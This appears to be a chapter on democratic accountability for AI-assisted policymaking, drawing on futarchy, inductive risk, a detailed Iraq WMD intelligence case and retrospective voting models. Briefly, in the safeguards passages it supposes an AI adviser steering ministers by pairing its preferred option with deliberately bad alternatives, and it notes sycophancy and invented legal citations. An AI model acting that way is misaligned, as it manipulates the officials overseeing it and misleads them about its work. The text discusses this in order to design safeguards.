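The economist Robin Hanson proposes a system called futarchy, in which nobody has to explain the analysis. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people bet on which policies will increase it. Under the basic rule in Hanson's *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly indicates that it would raise expected welfare.

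The bets are conditional on whether a policy passes. Suppose the government scores national welfare from 0 to 1, and a contract pays that score in dollars. Traders buy and sell the contract in two markets. Trades in the first are cancelled if the tax reform doesn't pass, and trades in the second are cancelled if it does. If the price is $0.62 in the first market and $0.60 in the second, traders expect the reform to raise welfare.

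Defining welfare would be a large political task. One measure in Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes, so that extra money counts for more when it goes to a poorer group. For example, workers might have a total income of 100 and pensioners 25. Reform A would raise the workers' income to 110, and reform B would raise the pensioners' income to 33. Reform B scores higher, at 15.7 against 15.5, although it adds less money. If representatives give workers double weight, reform A scores higher, at 26.0 against 25.7. The traders' forecasts are the same in both cases, so the representatives' choice of weights decides the policy.

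Hanson cites evidence that betting markets beat major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons for US presidential elections, but predicting an election is easier than predicting the effects of a tax reform. If AI systems became the best traders, the price would also reflect reasoning that no person could check. Hanson would presumably answer that anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it. Parliament could still debate how to measure welfare, but the price would not come with reasons that members could question.

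The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prices can mislead in the same way conditional forecasts can, because they don't isolate what the policy itself causes. An experiment that Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* illustrates the problem. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin that would either always land heads (a 59% chance) or always land tails (41%). Traders knew they would learn which kind it was before the market closed, and that the organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price. They bid much more for coin B, because the organiser would probably flip it only if it was certain to land heads.

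If parliament will drop a tax reform when the economy weakens, the reform's market price will reflect the strong economy in which it would pass. Hanson accepts that prices are misleading when new information arrives after people trade but before the government decides. He suggests letting people with inside information trade and announcing the decision's timing just beforehand. Prices are also reliable if the government decides at random. The first two remedies seem practical for an interest rate decision, but harder to apply to a bill that parliament amends for months.

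### Value judgments inside the analysis

Hanson's rule also requires someone to decide how "clearly" a market must favour a policy. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face a similar decision. No evidence proves a hypothesis with certainty, so they have to decide how much is enough based on how bad a mistake would be. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

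Let $M$ be the harm from failing to act when action was needed, and $F$ the harm from acting needlessly. Acting does less expected harm when the probability $p$ that action is needed satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed are equally bad, a government should act when the probability $p$ that action is needed is above 50%. If failing to act is 99 times as bad, it should act when $p$ is above 1%. If an AI adviser reports only that "the evidence is sufficient", its advice already includes a judgment about how bad each mistake would be.

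A common reply is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answers that reporting a probability of 15% means accepting the hypothesis that 15% is correct, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This answer is less convincing, since a rough probability still leaves most of the decision to the politician. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends a stronger version for scientists who advise policy makers. A ministry can remove much of the problem by requiring its AI adviser to give probabilities instead of verdicts, which an AI system can easily do for hundreds of questions.

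Value judgments made earlier in the analysis are harder to find. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, discusses studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers have to choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as statistically significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. If the true effect is two standard errors above zero, a one-sided test at the 5% level misses it about 36% of the time, and one at the 1% level misses it about 63% of the time. To reduce both errors, researchers need a better test, such as a study with more animals.

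Douglas argues that researchers make similar choices when they select methods, classify data and interpret results, and that public officials never see many of them. The finance minister's adviser forecast no job losses, which might mean losses too small to be statistically significant. Someone who worries more about unemployment than about revenue would want a different standard. An AI adviser may make thousands of these choices in one analysis, and asking for probabilities at the end won't reveal them.

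### Discovering aims along the way

People often don't know what they want until they see what a plan would do. The finance minister asked for more revenue and no job losses. If the first plan would take £900 a year from each pensioner, the minister may realise that protecting pensioners was also an aim. If an adviser goes straight from the original instructions to a finished bill, the minister has no chance to discover this.

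In a slower example from Christiano, people took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and understand how sexual talk in an office could silence and intimidate women. Even a society devoted to equality might have overlooked this, so its stated aims would not have been enough to guide an expert. He thinks argument between people with different ideas of justice helps them understand their own aims better.

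A ministry can deal with part of this by reviewing a plan, adding the missing aim and asking again, which takes much less work with AI. But then the minister learns about the trade-offs, while voters chose between party programmes before anyone had calculated them. Parliament therefore needs to see the rejected plans as well as the final one. Hanson's system would adapt more slowly, since Hanson suggests its democratic part could be slower and less expert than today if values change more slowly than beliefs about policy. Broad values may change that slowly, but people can change how much weight they give to pensioners' incomes within an afternoon.

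### Whoever drafts the options

Even people with firm aims can choose differently when someone describes the same options in another way. A treatment that 90% of patients survive sounds better than one that kills 10%. Ivanković argues that whoever sets up a public choice can therefore influence which values people express. Christiano agrees that this influence can threaten democratic decision-making and hopes that argument between opponents will limit it.

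Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses Chinese history to show how a ruler can keep the right to decide while officials gain most of the power. Niu describes three mechanisms, each from a different dynasty:

- **Punishing dissent.** In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet and others said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted the ones who had told the truth, and the rest learned not to contradict him.
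- **Controlling which papers reach the ruler.** After a rebellion, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They didn't need to forge anything, because a report of famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign could not affect the decision.
- **Drafting the default reply.** The first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 and was left with more documents than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could reject it with his red brush, but approving it took much less effort.

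Zhao Gao's test corresponds fairly loosely to the training on human ratings that makes models sycophantic, since Zhao Gao wanted to frighten people and AI developers are usually trying to make a model helpful. The Tang example fits better. Many AI systems search a collection of documents and pass only the closest matches to the model that writes the answer, so a minister doesn't see what the search left out. Niu's example for the Ming secretaries is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a US lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked professional, and checking it would have taken more work than accepting it.

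Niu also tests whether countries whose administrations are more digital have fewer publicly known AI failures, using data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures failures by whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on public sources such as news reports, recorded any incident in a country that year. Digital administration is measured by the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Niu compares each country with itself over time, allows for a general trend and uses the previous year's index.

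A 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only weakly significant. A second method gave a result in the same direction that was significant at the 5% level, but it could use only six of the countries. The index did not predict the number of incidents per million people. Niu interprets this as a sign of a quieter system, but not necessarily a safer one.

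The evidence for that reading is weak. Ten countries are too few for reliable standard errors, and the United Nations publishes the index only every two years. Niu says the estimate for the number of incidents covers only cases with a recorded incident, but it uses the same 80 country-years as the main estimate, including some with no recorded incidents. The database also includes failures by private companies, and it is not obvious why better online government services would hide a car maker's software fault.

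Above all, a country may have few recorded incidents because little went wrong or because few failures became known, and Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish these explanations. Niu points to the Australian Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, and to the Dutch tax authority's wrongful pursuit of families claiming childcare benefits. Both countries had highly digital governments, and both schemes did harm for a long time before the government corrected them. Two chosen cases cannot establish a general pattern, but they do show that Christiano's alarms can fail even when the system is much simpler than an AI adviser.

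### Closing schools in an epidemic

These objections can all apply to a single decision. Suppose a new virus is spreading, and a government asks its AI adviser whether to close schools for six weeks. The adviser estimates a 15% chance that hospitals will run out of beds if schools stay open. A minister who thinks running out of beds would be nine times as bad as a needless closure should close schools if the probability is above 10%, while one who thinks it would be three times as bad should close them only if it is above 25%. Two ministers who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether to close schools.

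The choice of measure matters as much. Imagine that closing schools would prevent 4,000 deaths, mostly among people with about eight years left to live, saving about 32,000 years of life. Spending the same money on protecting people at work would prevent 1,000 deaths among people with about 40 years left, saving about 40,000. An adviser asked to prevent deaths would recommend closing schools, while one asked to save years of life would recommend protecting people at work. If the minister asked the adviser only to "limit the harm", the adviser would have to pick a measure, and the minister might not notice.

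The government might also discover an aim halfway through. It could begin by promising to put health first, then learn in the third week that poorer children are losing far more teaching than others. And if the adviser's draft listed only full school closure, partial closure or no closure, ministers might never consider teaching outdoors or paying older teachers to stay at home.

| Question | What an AI adviser can estimate | What stays political |
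|---|---|---|
| When to act | The chance that hospitals run out of beds | How high the chance must be |
| Whom to protect | Deaths by age and lost teaching by family income | How to weigh one group's losses against another's |
| What to rule out | How much a curfew would slow the virus | Whether the government may impose one at all |
| What to consider | The likely effects of each option | Which options deserve a hearing |
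| When to stop | Infections after schools reopen | How much illness to accept |

A government that answers only the second question has left the adviser to make most of the political choices.

### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to require several options, each with a statement of who gains, who loses and which value judgment favours it. Niu would also require a written case against the main recommendation and a record of how officials resolved the disagreement. Ministers would have more to read, and an adviser could easily defeat the requirement for several options by presenting its favourite alongside two obviously bad alternatives. Letting the opposition add an option would help. A ministry could also describe the same options differently to two groups of officials and see whether they choose differently.

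Logs of what the adviser left out are meant to address the problem of the Tang eunuchs. Niu proposes that, for important decisions, the system list the documents it found but excluded, with a standard reason for each. Nobody would read a list of 10,000 documents, but reviewers could check a random sample. If the system had wrongly excluded 3% of them, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one wrongly excluded document. The sample would probably miss a single crucial report, though, and the log wouldn't show options that nobody thought of. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests also recording each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, with new procedures when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies.

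The work of producing and reviewing records adds up. Caputo describes a US air-quality standard where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo hopes AI will help courts and legislators search such records and find the assumptions that matter. It probably will, but courts and legislators would then be relying on AI to oversee AI.

Niu proposes deliberate delay so that approving a high-risk decision takes more than clicking a button. An official would have to wait, and then ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down reasons before approving it. Niu expects private companies to avoid this because it slows them down, and suggests that governments require it when they buy AI systems. For the tax reform, a month's delay would do little harm. In an epidemic in which cases double every four days, a week's delay would mean more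 than three times as many infections. Delay also doesn't help if officials spend the time on something else and sign the draft at the end.

When waiting would be too harmful, a government can act on a small scale first. It could introduce the new tax credits in 20 of 200 districts, chosen by lottery, and end the trial if employment fell there. The lottery also avoids the problem with coin B, because the state of the economy doesn't determine which districts get the credits. But similar families would pay different taxes for a year, and people may respond less to a credit they expect to disappear. Some policies also can't be usefully reversed. For example, reopening schools doesn't give children back the six weeks of classes they missed.

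Expiry dates help offset the advantage of a ready-made draft. A law with a three-year limit ends unless members vote to keep it, whereas a policy normally continues if parliament does nothing. Renewal votes take up parliamentary time, and expiry dates make it harder for families and businesses to plan. A useful law could also lapse because of an unrelated political fight. Renewal can become routine, especially if the same adviser drafts the case for it. Parliament can make that less likely by writing into the original law the revenue and employment figures it expects and the losses it is willing to accept.

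## What happened after leaders acted on mistaken intelligence about Iraq?

Small trials and expiry dates are little help with a decision to go to war. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. Their governments had told legislatures and voters that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Almost nobody outside the two governments could check this, because most of the evidence was secret. Iraq turned out to have dismantled its weapons programmes. Inquiries later published internal documents, which provide unusually good evidence of what happened to the leaders, their advisers and the institutions that should have held them to account.

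### What the governments claimed

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, signed a foreword. A week later the US intelligence agencies gave Congress a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme and could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade. They also thought Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. According to an essay from the US think tank FPRI, no earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. The analysts took the higher figure from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991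 Gulf War, not from new information.

Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that he was outside Iraq for some of the time he claimed to have worked on the weapons. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), from a British inquiry led by a former head of the civil service, says that Britain received what appear to be the same man's reports through another country's intelligence service. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) could not speak to him directly until well after the war, and the reports it received contained an important error: the laboratories he described would have produced a wet slurry, which doesn't keep long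 enough to stockpile. The main grounds for thinking that Iraq had fresh stocks of biological agents therefore depended partly on an error in relaying an unreliable story.

The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The underlying report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving munitions into position. Analysts thought this meant moving battlefield weapons from nearby stores to army units, but they left that out of both the secret assessment and the dossier. Some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles, which would have been far more alarming. Blair said he learned only after the war that the claim referred to battlefield weapons. SIS later doubted one of the people who had passed the report along.

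### How the doubts disappeared

British analysts had repeatedly told ministers that their own knowledge was very limited. In July 2004 Michael Howard, the leader of the opposition, read some of these warnings to the Commons and compared them with what Blair had told the public. His examples are in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. The table adds more examples from the Butler Review, from FPRI and, for the US estimate, from The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*.

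| Subject | What analysts wrote in secret | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| British intelligence in general | "sporadic and patchy" (March 2002) | "extensive, detailed and authoritative" |
| Chemical and biological weapons | "know little" about Iraq's work since late 1998 | Production "established beyond doubt" |
| Mobile laboratories | A new informant described equipment for making protein supplements, which could also make biological agents | Intelligence "confirms" that Iraq has mobile weapons facilities |
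| Aluminium tubes | They would need substantial re-engineering before Iraq could use them to enrich uranium | No mention of the re-engineering |
| US intelligence in general | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | A CIA paper without phrases such as "we judge" |

Some of this loss was probably unintentional, since anyone who shortens a long assessment is likely to cut the qualifications, but some of it was deliberate persuasion. FPRI quotes a member of Blair's communications staff who suggested issuing the dossier in the JIC's name to make it more interesting to the media. He also thought that the more the government advertised that unsupported assertions came from intelligence, the better. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a much longer British investigation chaired by John Chilcot, similarly found that the government wanted people to see the dossier as the JIC's work so that it would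 carry authority with Parliament and the public.

At least one expert objected before the dossier was published. Brian Jones ran the defence intelligence branch that specialised in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On 19 September 2002 he wrote to his managers that the dossier was too certain about chemical weapons. He thought Iraq had probably continued to produce chemical agents, but his staff had seen no intelligence that showed it. His managers replied that another report, which he was not allowed to read, justified the wording.

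That report came from a new source whom SIS was still testing. SIS was afraid of exposing him, so only a few senior people saw what he had said. The head of SIS told Blair about the source on 12 September, adding that he was unproven, but the few people in Britain who could judge the report's technical quality had never seen it. The JIC approved the dossier without knowing this. SIS withdrew the source's reports as unreliable in July 2003.

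### What legislators knew when they voted

The House of Representatives authorised the use of force by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October 2002, and the Senate followed by 77 to 23 the next day. Members had had about ten days to read the secret estimate. The agencies had written it in less than three weeks, although the officials in charge of such estimates prefer about three months. Congressional aides later told the Washington Post that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. The public could read only the CIA's paper, which Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called a "vivid and terrifying case for war". Graham had seen the secret version and voted against authorising force.

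British MPs had less to go on, because they had the dossier and the government's statements but not the JIC's assessments. Even the Cabinet often lacked written evidence. *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad* (Hennessy, 2004) describes how ministers discussed Iraq at 24 Cabinet meetings, mostly on the basis of unscripted talks by Blair and a few colleagues, although officials had written excellent papers. On 18 March 2003 the Commons voted 396 to 217 against an amendment saying that the case for war was not yet established, then voted 412 to 149 to approve the war.

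Some politicians still reached the right conclusion. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the Cabinet the day before the vote and told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense. He was not a weapons expert, though he had received intelligence briefings that most MPs had not. Legislators could therefore still debate the matter, but with difficulty.

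By then there was also evidence that didn't depend on secret sources. UN inspectors had carried out about 700 inspections at 500 sites without finding any of the weapons, as The Conversation notes. A short calculation shows how much this should have mattered. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had the weapons, and let $s$ be the chance that inspectors would find nothing if it did. If inspectors were certain to find nothing when there was nothing to find, then after the failed search the analyst should believe in the weapons with probability

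$$\frac{0.9\,s}{0.9\,s+0.1}$$

If the weapons had a 30% chance of escaping the search, the analyst's confidence should fall from 90% to 73%. If they had a 10% chance, it should fall to 47%. It should stay at 90% only if the weapons were certain to escape the search.

The JIC's reasoning resembled this last case. The Iraq Inquiry found that analysts attributed the lack of evidence to concealment and treated Iraq's denials as further deception. Neither they nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. The inquiry concluded that the JIC should have formally reassessed its judgments, certainly after chief inspector Hans Blix's report of 7 March 2003.

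### What each inquiry could ask

The British government used its majority to resist an independent inquiry. Opposition parties proposed one in the Commons in June, July and October 2003, and lost each time. Blair gave way only in early 2004, after President George W. Bush decided to set up an inquiry in the United States. Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee had already investigated the decision to go to war, but Hennessy finds that it could discover far less than came out at a judge's inquiry later in 2003 into the death of David Kelly. Kelly was a weapons expert who killed himself after the government's dispute with the BBC about the dossier exposed him as a journalist's source. Parliament's specialist intelligence committee had better access, but later complained that it had not received eight relevant JIC papers.

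The remits of the official inquiries had a large effect on whom they could blame.

| Inquiry | Set up by | Main findings | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | The committee itself | The US agencies' main judgments were overstated or unsupported | What officials told the public, until a later report in 2008 |
| Butler Review, 2004 | Blair | The dossier placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, but nobody deliberately distorted it | Whether going to war was right |
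| WMD Commission, 2005 | Bush | The agencies were "dead wrong", but reported what they believed | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Iraq Inquiry, 2016 | Blair's successor, Gordon Brown | Ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and war was not a last resort | Whether the war was legal |

President Bush's order did not direct the US commission to examine how policymakers used intelligence, according to its co-chairman, Laurence Silberman (Voice of America, 2005). Some commentators treated the commission's findings as clearing Bush of lying about the weapons. Media Matters (2006), a group that criticises conservative media, replied that the commission had not investigated whether he had lied.

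*IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) summarises the Senate committee's first report, which concentrated on the agencies and appeared about four months before the presidential election. The committee left its comparison of officials' speeches with the available intelligence for a later report, published in June 2008, Bush's last year in office. The Iraq Inquiry had the broadest remit and found the most fault with the government, but it reported nine years after Blair left office, when voters could no longer do much with its findings.

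### Were the leaders misled?

Defenders of the two leaders mostly blame the agencies. The WMD Commission (2005) told Bush that his advisers had honestly reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". His daily intelligence briefings had also overstated the case, using attention-grabbing headlines and repeatedly using doubtful information. According to The Vindicator, Silberman suggested when pressed that a steady stream of exaggerated information had misled the president.

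FPRI argues that the leaders also pressed for the answer they received. They did not have to order anyone to change a conclusion, because analysts could tell from their repeated questions what they wanted to hear. Assessments on both sides of the Atlantic became more alarming from the summer of 2002, although the agencies had little new evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues more cautiously that the change in US assessments suggests but does not prove undue influence.

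The WMD Commission found that analysts had not changed their judgments under political pressure. Slate's *The Big Idea* objects that the commission defined politicization very narrowly, as altering a judgment because of pressure to reach a particular conclusion. This definition excludes an analyst who guesses what would be welcome and keeps quiet about the rest. As an example, Slate quotes an account in which the Department of Energy did not want to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme.

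It can be hard to tell improper pressure from good questioning. The WMD Commission wanted leaders to press analysts harder, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", and to make them explain what they didn't know. Leaders who do this should press just as hard when they like the answer. When the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, read a draft paper on several countries' weapons programmes in March 2002, he had instead decided what it should show before the evidence showed it. The Iraq Inquiry quotes his comment that the paper had to show why Iraq was an exceptional threat and did not quite do so yet.

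The charge that leaders overstated the intelligence has the strongest support. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and noted that this conclusion did not rely on hindsight. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the Senate's 2008 report also found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the Bush administration's claims.

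These explanations are compatible. Blair probably did believe that Iraq had the weapons. His government made plans to protect British troops against them, and Blix, who had no reason to exaggerate, also thought in early 2003 that Iraq still had some. But Blair also told the country that the evidence was much better than it was.

### What happened to the people responsible

Blair answered the Butler Review in the Commons on 14 July 2004, the day it came out. He accepted "full personal responsibility" for how the government had presented the issue and for any errors. He said that the evidence had been less certain than the government had claimed, that nobody had lied, and that removing Saddam Hussein had not been a mistake. Howard replied that the issue was Blair's credibility and asked whether the country would believe him if he identified another threat. Blair pointed out that Howard had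 supported the war and still did.

In terms of the three stages of accountability, Parliament eventually received a good deal of information and debated it seriously, but the judgment had few consequences. This was partly because Howard's opposition party had trusted the same claims and voted the same way as the government, so it could not easily demand that the government resign over them.

Few people in government lost their jobs over the intelligence. Cabinet ministers Robin Cook and Clare Short resigned in 2003 because they opposed the government's policy. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, left in July 2004, officially for personal reasons. John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC and overseen the dossier, became head of SIS. Butler's committee had said it hoped he would take the job. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004) records that Blair's opponents called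 Butler's findings the "no blame" report.

Some of the heaviest penalties fell on critics. The BBC's chairman and director-general resigned in January 2004 after the Kelly inquiry criticised the broadcaster's report that the government had exaggerated the dossier. According to the Los Angeles Times, CIA analysts argued after the war that the agency should admit Curveball had fooled it, and they were forced out of their jobs. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the WMD Commission's report describes their treatment about 200 pages in, just after the finding that there was no politicization.

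Both leaders faced voters fairly soon, and both won. Bush received 50.7% of the vote in November 2004. In *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), David Karol and Edward Miguel compared the change in his vote since 2000 across states with different numbers of casualties, and estimated that without the roughly 10,000 American deaths and injuries he would have won nearly two percentage points more of the national vote. Labour won the British election of May 2005, but its vote fell from 41% to 35% and its majority from more than 160 seats to 66. Iraq was one of several reasons, and nobody can say exactly how many votes Labour lost because of it.

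Karol and Miguel's result suggests that Bush lost votes because of the war, but it measures how people reacted to casualties, not to bad intelligence. If the invasion had gone smoothly, he might have lost very few votes over the same false claims. In this case, the war's results were a poor guide to how carefully leaders had handled the evidence. British voters also had an awkward choice, because the main alternative to Labour had supported the war too.

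The most lasting political damage may have been to Blair's successors. In August 2013 David Cameron's government asked the Commons to support military action in principle after a chemical attack in Syria. It published the JIC's assessment separately from its own case, an option that Butler's committee had listed but did not prefer. MPs rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272, and many mentioned Iraq. UN inspectors soon confirmed that the attack had involved the nerve agent sarin. Parliament had become less willing to defer to official claims but still could not check them, so it also risked rejecting accurate ones.

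### What the agencies changed

The intelligence agencies were easier to reform than the politicians. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's full report, records a witness's statement that since the Butler Review, the front page of every Joint Intelligence Committee assessment has included a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. The box lets analysts state a firm judgment while making its limitations hard for a busy minister to miss, but the minister can still leave those limitations out of a speech.

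Butler's committee therefore wanted to separate assessment from advocacy more clearly. It preferred governments to write such documents themselves, with the JIC checking the intelligence but not lending its name. To protect dissent, it suggested letting defence intelligence staff like Jones take concerns to an independent counsellor. It thought the chairman of the JIC should be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in their last job, with no promotion to hope for.

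In the United States, analytic standards issued in 2007 require intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These rules are sensible, and an AI adviser could follow most of them more consistently than a tired, rushed analyst. But a person still has to judge whether the stated uncertainty is honest. Under these rules, the agencies that overestimated Iraq's weapons would probably still have assigned "high confidence" to some of the claims that turned out to be wrong.

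### How far the comparison with AI goes

Secrecy caused most of the verification gap over Iraq. Jones and his staff could have assessed the new source's report if they had been allowed to see it. A few more security clearances, or a rule that experts must see such reports, would have narrowed the gap considerably. The finance ministry's economists already have all 400 pages of the AI adviser's explanation and still can't tell whether the reform is a good idea. Butler's reforms would help them only with the parts of the advice that a competent person could check.

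After the invasion, inspectors could search Iraq, which made the claims about stockpiles unusually easy to test. A revenue forecast is also easy to test. But the search did not settle the political argument, because by October 2004 Blair was emphasising Saddam Hussein's intention to restart his weapons programmes, which was not the explanation he had given before the war. A search cannot disprove an intention as clearly as it can disprove a stockpile. A finance minister whose reform missed its 3% revenue target could similarly say that its real purpose was growth over twenty years. This is another reason to put the purpose and the forecast on record before parliament votes.

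Inquiries also relied on many people who had seen the drafts or known of the doubts. Analysts kept memos, officials exchanged emails and witnesses contradicted each other under questioning. An AI adviser could remove many of these people from the process. If a single system collects the evidence, assesses it and drafts the minister's speech, there may be nobody in Jones's position to object, and an inquiry may have no witnesses except the minister and a few officials who approved the result.

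Records could be better with AI, though. Hennessy reports that officials took minutes of only three of the roughly 17 meetings held each day in Blair's office. A ministry could automatically save every exchange with its AI adviser. It could also preserve the exact version of the system, so that an inquiry could ask it the original question again years later. The record might still not show what led to the recommendation, but it would show what advice the minister received. An inquiry could then compare that advice with the minister's speech to parliament to see which warnings the minister left out. This would take no expertise in economics, just as Howard needed none in chemical weapons to compare "sporadic and patchy" with "beyond doubt".

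Leaders can shape a request for AI advice at least as easily as they shaped requests for intelligence on Iraq. A minister who tells an AI adviser to show why eleven tax brackets are necessary will probably get a persuasive case for them. If the ministry must keep a record of its instructions, an inquiry can read them and ask the question again in neutral wording. If the adviser then recommended keeping five brackets, members of parliament would have good reason to question the minister, even if they could not assess either tax schedule.

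## Can voters judge a government by results alone?

In 2004, American voters judged George W. Bush partly by the number of casualties in Iraq, before some of the inquiries into the war had begun and without having to assess any intelligence. Voters could judge a government that relies on AI policy advice in the same way. They could ignore the finance ministry's 400 pages, wait to see what happens to revenue and jobs, and reward or punish the government for the results. Such retrospective voting seems to preserve accountability, because a voter who can't follow the reasoning behind a tax reform may still know whether life has got better or worse.

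In 1966 the political scientist V. O. Key defended the idea that voters can judge a government by its results. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) summarises his argument that politicians who expect voters to judge their performance will work hard and use their initiative when something unexpected happens between elections. Campaign promises can't cover events like a new virus or a banking crisis. Later research, including a 1981 book by Morris Fiorina, found that voters respond to how incumbents perform. The state of the economy affected a government's chances of re-election in virtually every country researchers had studied by then.

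### Re-election as a reward for effort

Ferejohn built a simple model of how this could work. In each term, the politician in office sees how favourable conditions are, $\theta$, and then decides how much effort to make, $a$. The voter receives $a\theta$, so the same effort achieves more in good times than in bad ones. The politician receives $W-\phi(a)$, where $W$ is the value of holding office for a term and $\phi(a)$ is the cost of the effort. The voter sees only the result, not the effort or the conditions, and re-elects the politician if

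$$a\theta \ge K$$

where $K$ is the standard the voter has set.

A politician who wants another term will do just enough to get it, which takes an effort of $K/\theta$. This is worthwhile only if the burden of that effort, $\phi(K/\theta)$, is no more than the value of staying in office, $D$. When conditions are too bad, the politician makes no effort and accepts defeat. The voter therefore has to avoid setting the standard, $K$, too low or too high. Suppose that the burden equals the effort, that $D$ is 1 and that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The voter then gets $K(1-K)$ on average, which is 0.25 for a standard of 0.5 but 0.16 for a standard of 0.2 or 0.8.

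This calculation treats $D$ as fixed, but a politician values office more if later terms will be easier to win. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, showed that Ferejohn had overlooked this when working out the best standard. Voters do better by starting strict and becoming more lenient. In one example, the chance of re-election rises from 50% after the first term towards about 68%.

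Voters in this model don't understand policy, with or without an AI adviser, so they judge a minister by results. A minister who wants to be re-elected therefore still has reason to choose a good system, give it careful instructions and look for mistakes. But the adviser may produce good results even if the minister does none of this. Suppose it contributes 0.5 by itself, so that the voter receives $0.5+a\theta$. A minister can then meet the old standard of 0.5 without any effort. To get the same effort as before, voters would have to raise the standard to 1. They would need to know how well the adviser would have done under an idle minister, which is hard even for economists to work out.

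Disagreement among voters is a more serious problem. Ferejohn finds that voters lose all control of the politician if each group cares only about its own share. Imagine that pensioners, parents and young workers are equally numerous and each demand £10 billion. The politician needs only two groups, so the third gets nothing and would do better to ask for £9 billion. The group it displaces then asks for £8 billion, and the bidding continues until nobody demands anything. Voters can prevent this by judging the government on a shared measure, such as national income, instead of their own share. But they have to agree on the measure, and a government could divide them more easily with an AI adviser that could predict how each group would react to a tax change.

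### Choosing competent governments

Ferejohn assumed that all politicians are equally able and want the same things, so the voter's only problem was to make them try. In real elections, voters also have to pick good governments. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012) separates these two aims, which he calls sanctioning poor performance and selecting good types. The aims can conflict. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) set out the argument that voters who look ahead will always choose the candidate they expect to do better, so they won't carry out a threat to remove a government just to punish it. The conflict disappears if the good types are politicians who would behave well even without the threat of removal, because removing a shirker then also helps voters select a better government.

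For selection to work, results have to reveal something about the government. Suppose that competent governments get good results 70% of the time and others 50%, and that voters think a new government is equally likely to be either. After a bad result, the chance that it is competent is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.5}=37.5\%$$

The voters have good reason to try the opposition, which still has a 50% chance of being competent. Now suppose that competent and incompetent governments follow the same AI adviser and both succeed 75% of the time. A bad result is then equally likely under either, so the chance that the incumbent is competent stays at 50%. If competent governments vet the advice slightly better, and succeed 75% of the time against 72% for the others, a bad result lowers that chance to about 47%.

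| How governments decide | Competent governments succeed | Others succeed | Chance of competence after a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 70% | 50% | 58% | 37.5% |
| Both follow the same AI adviser | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
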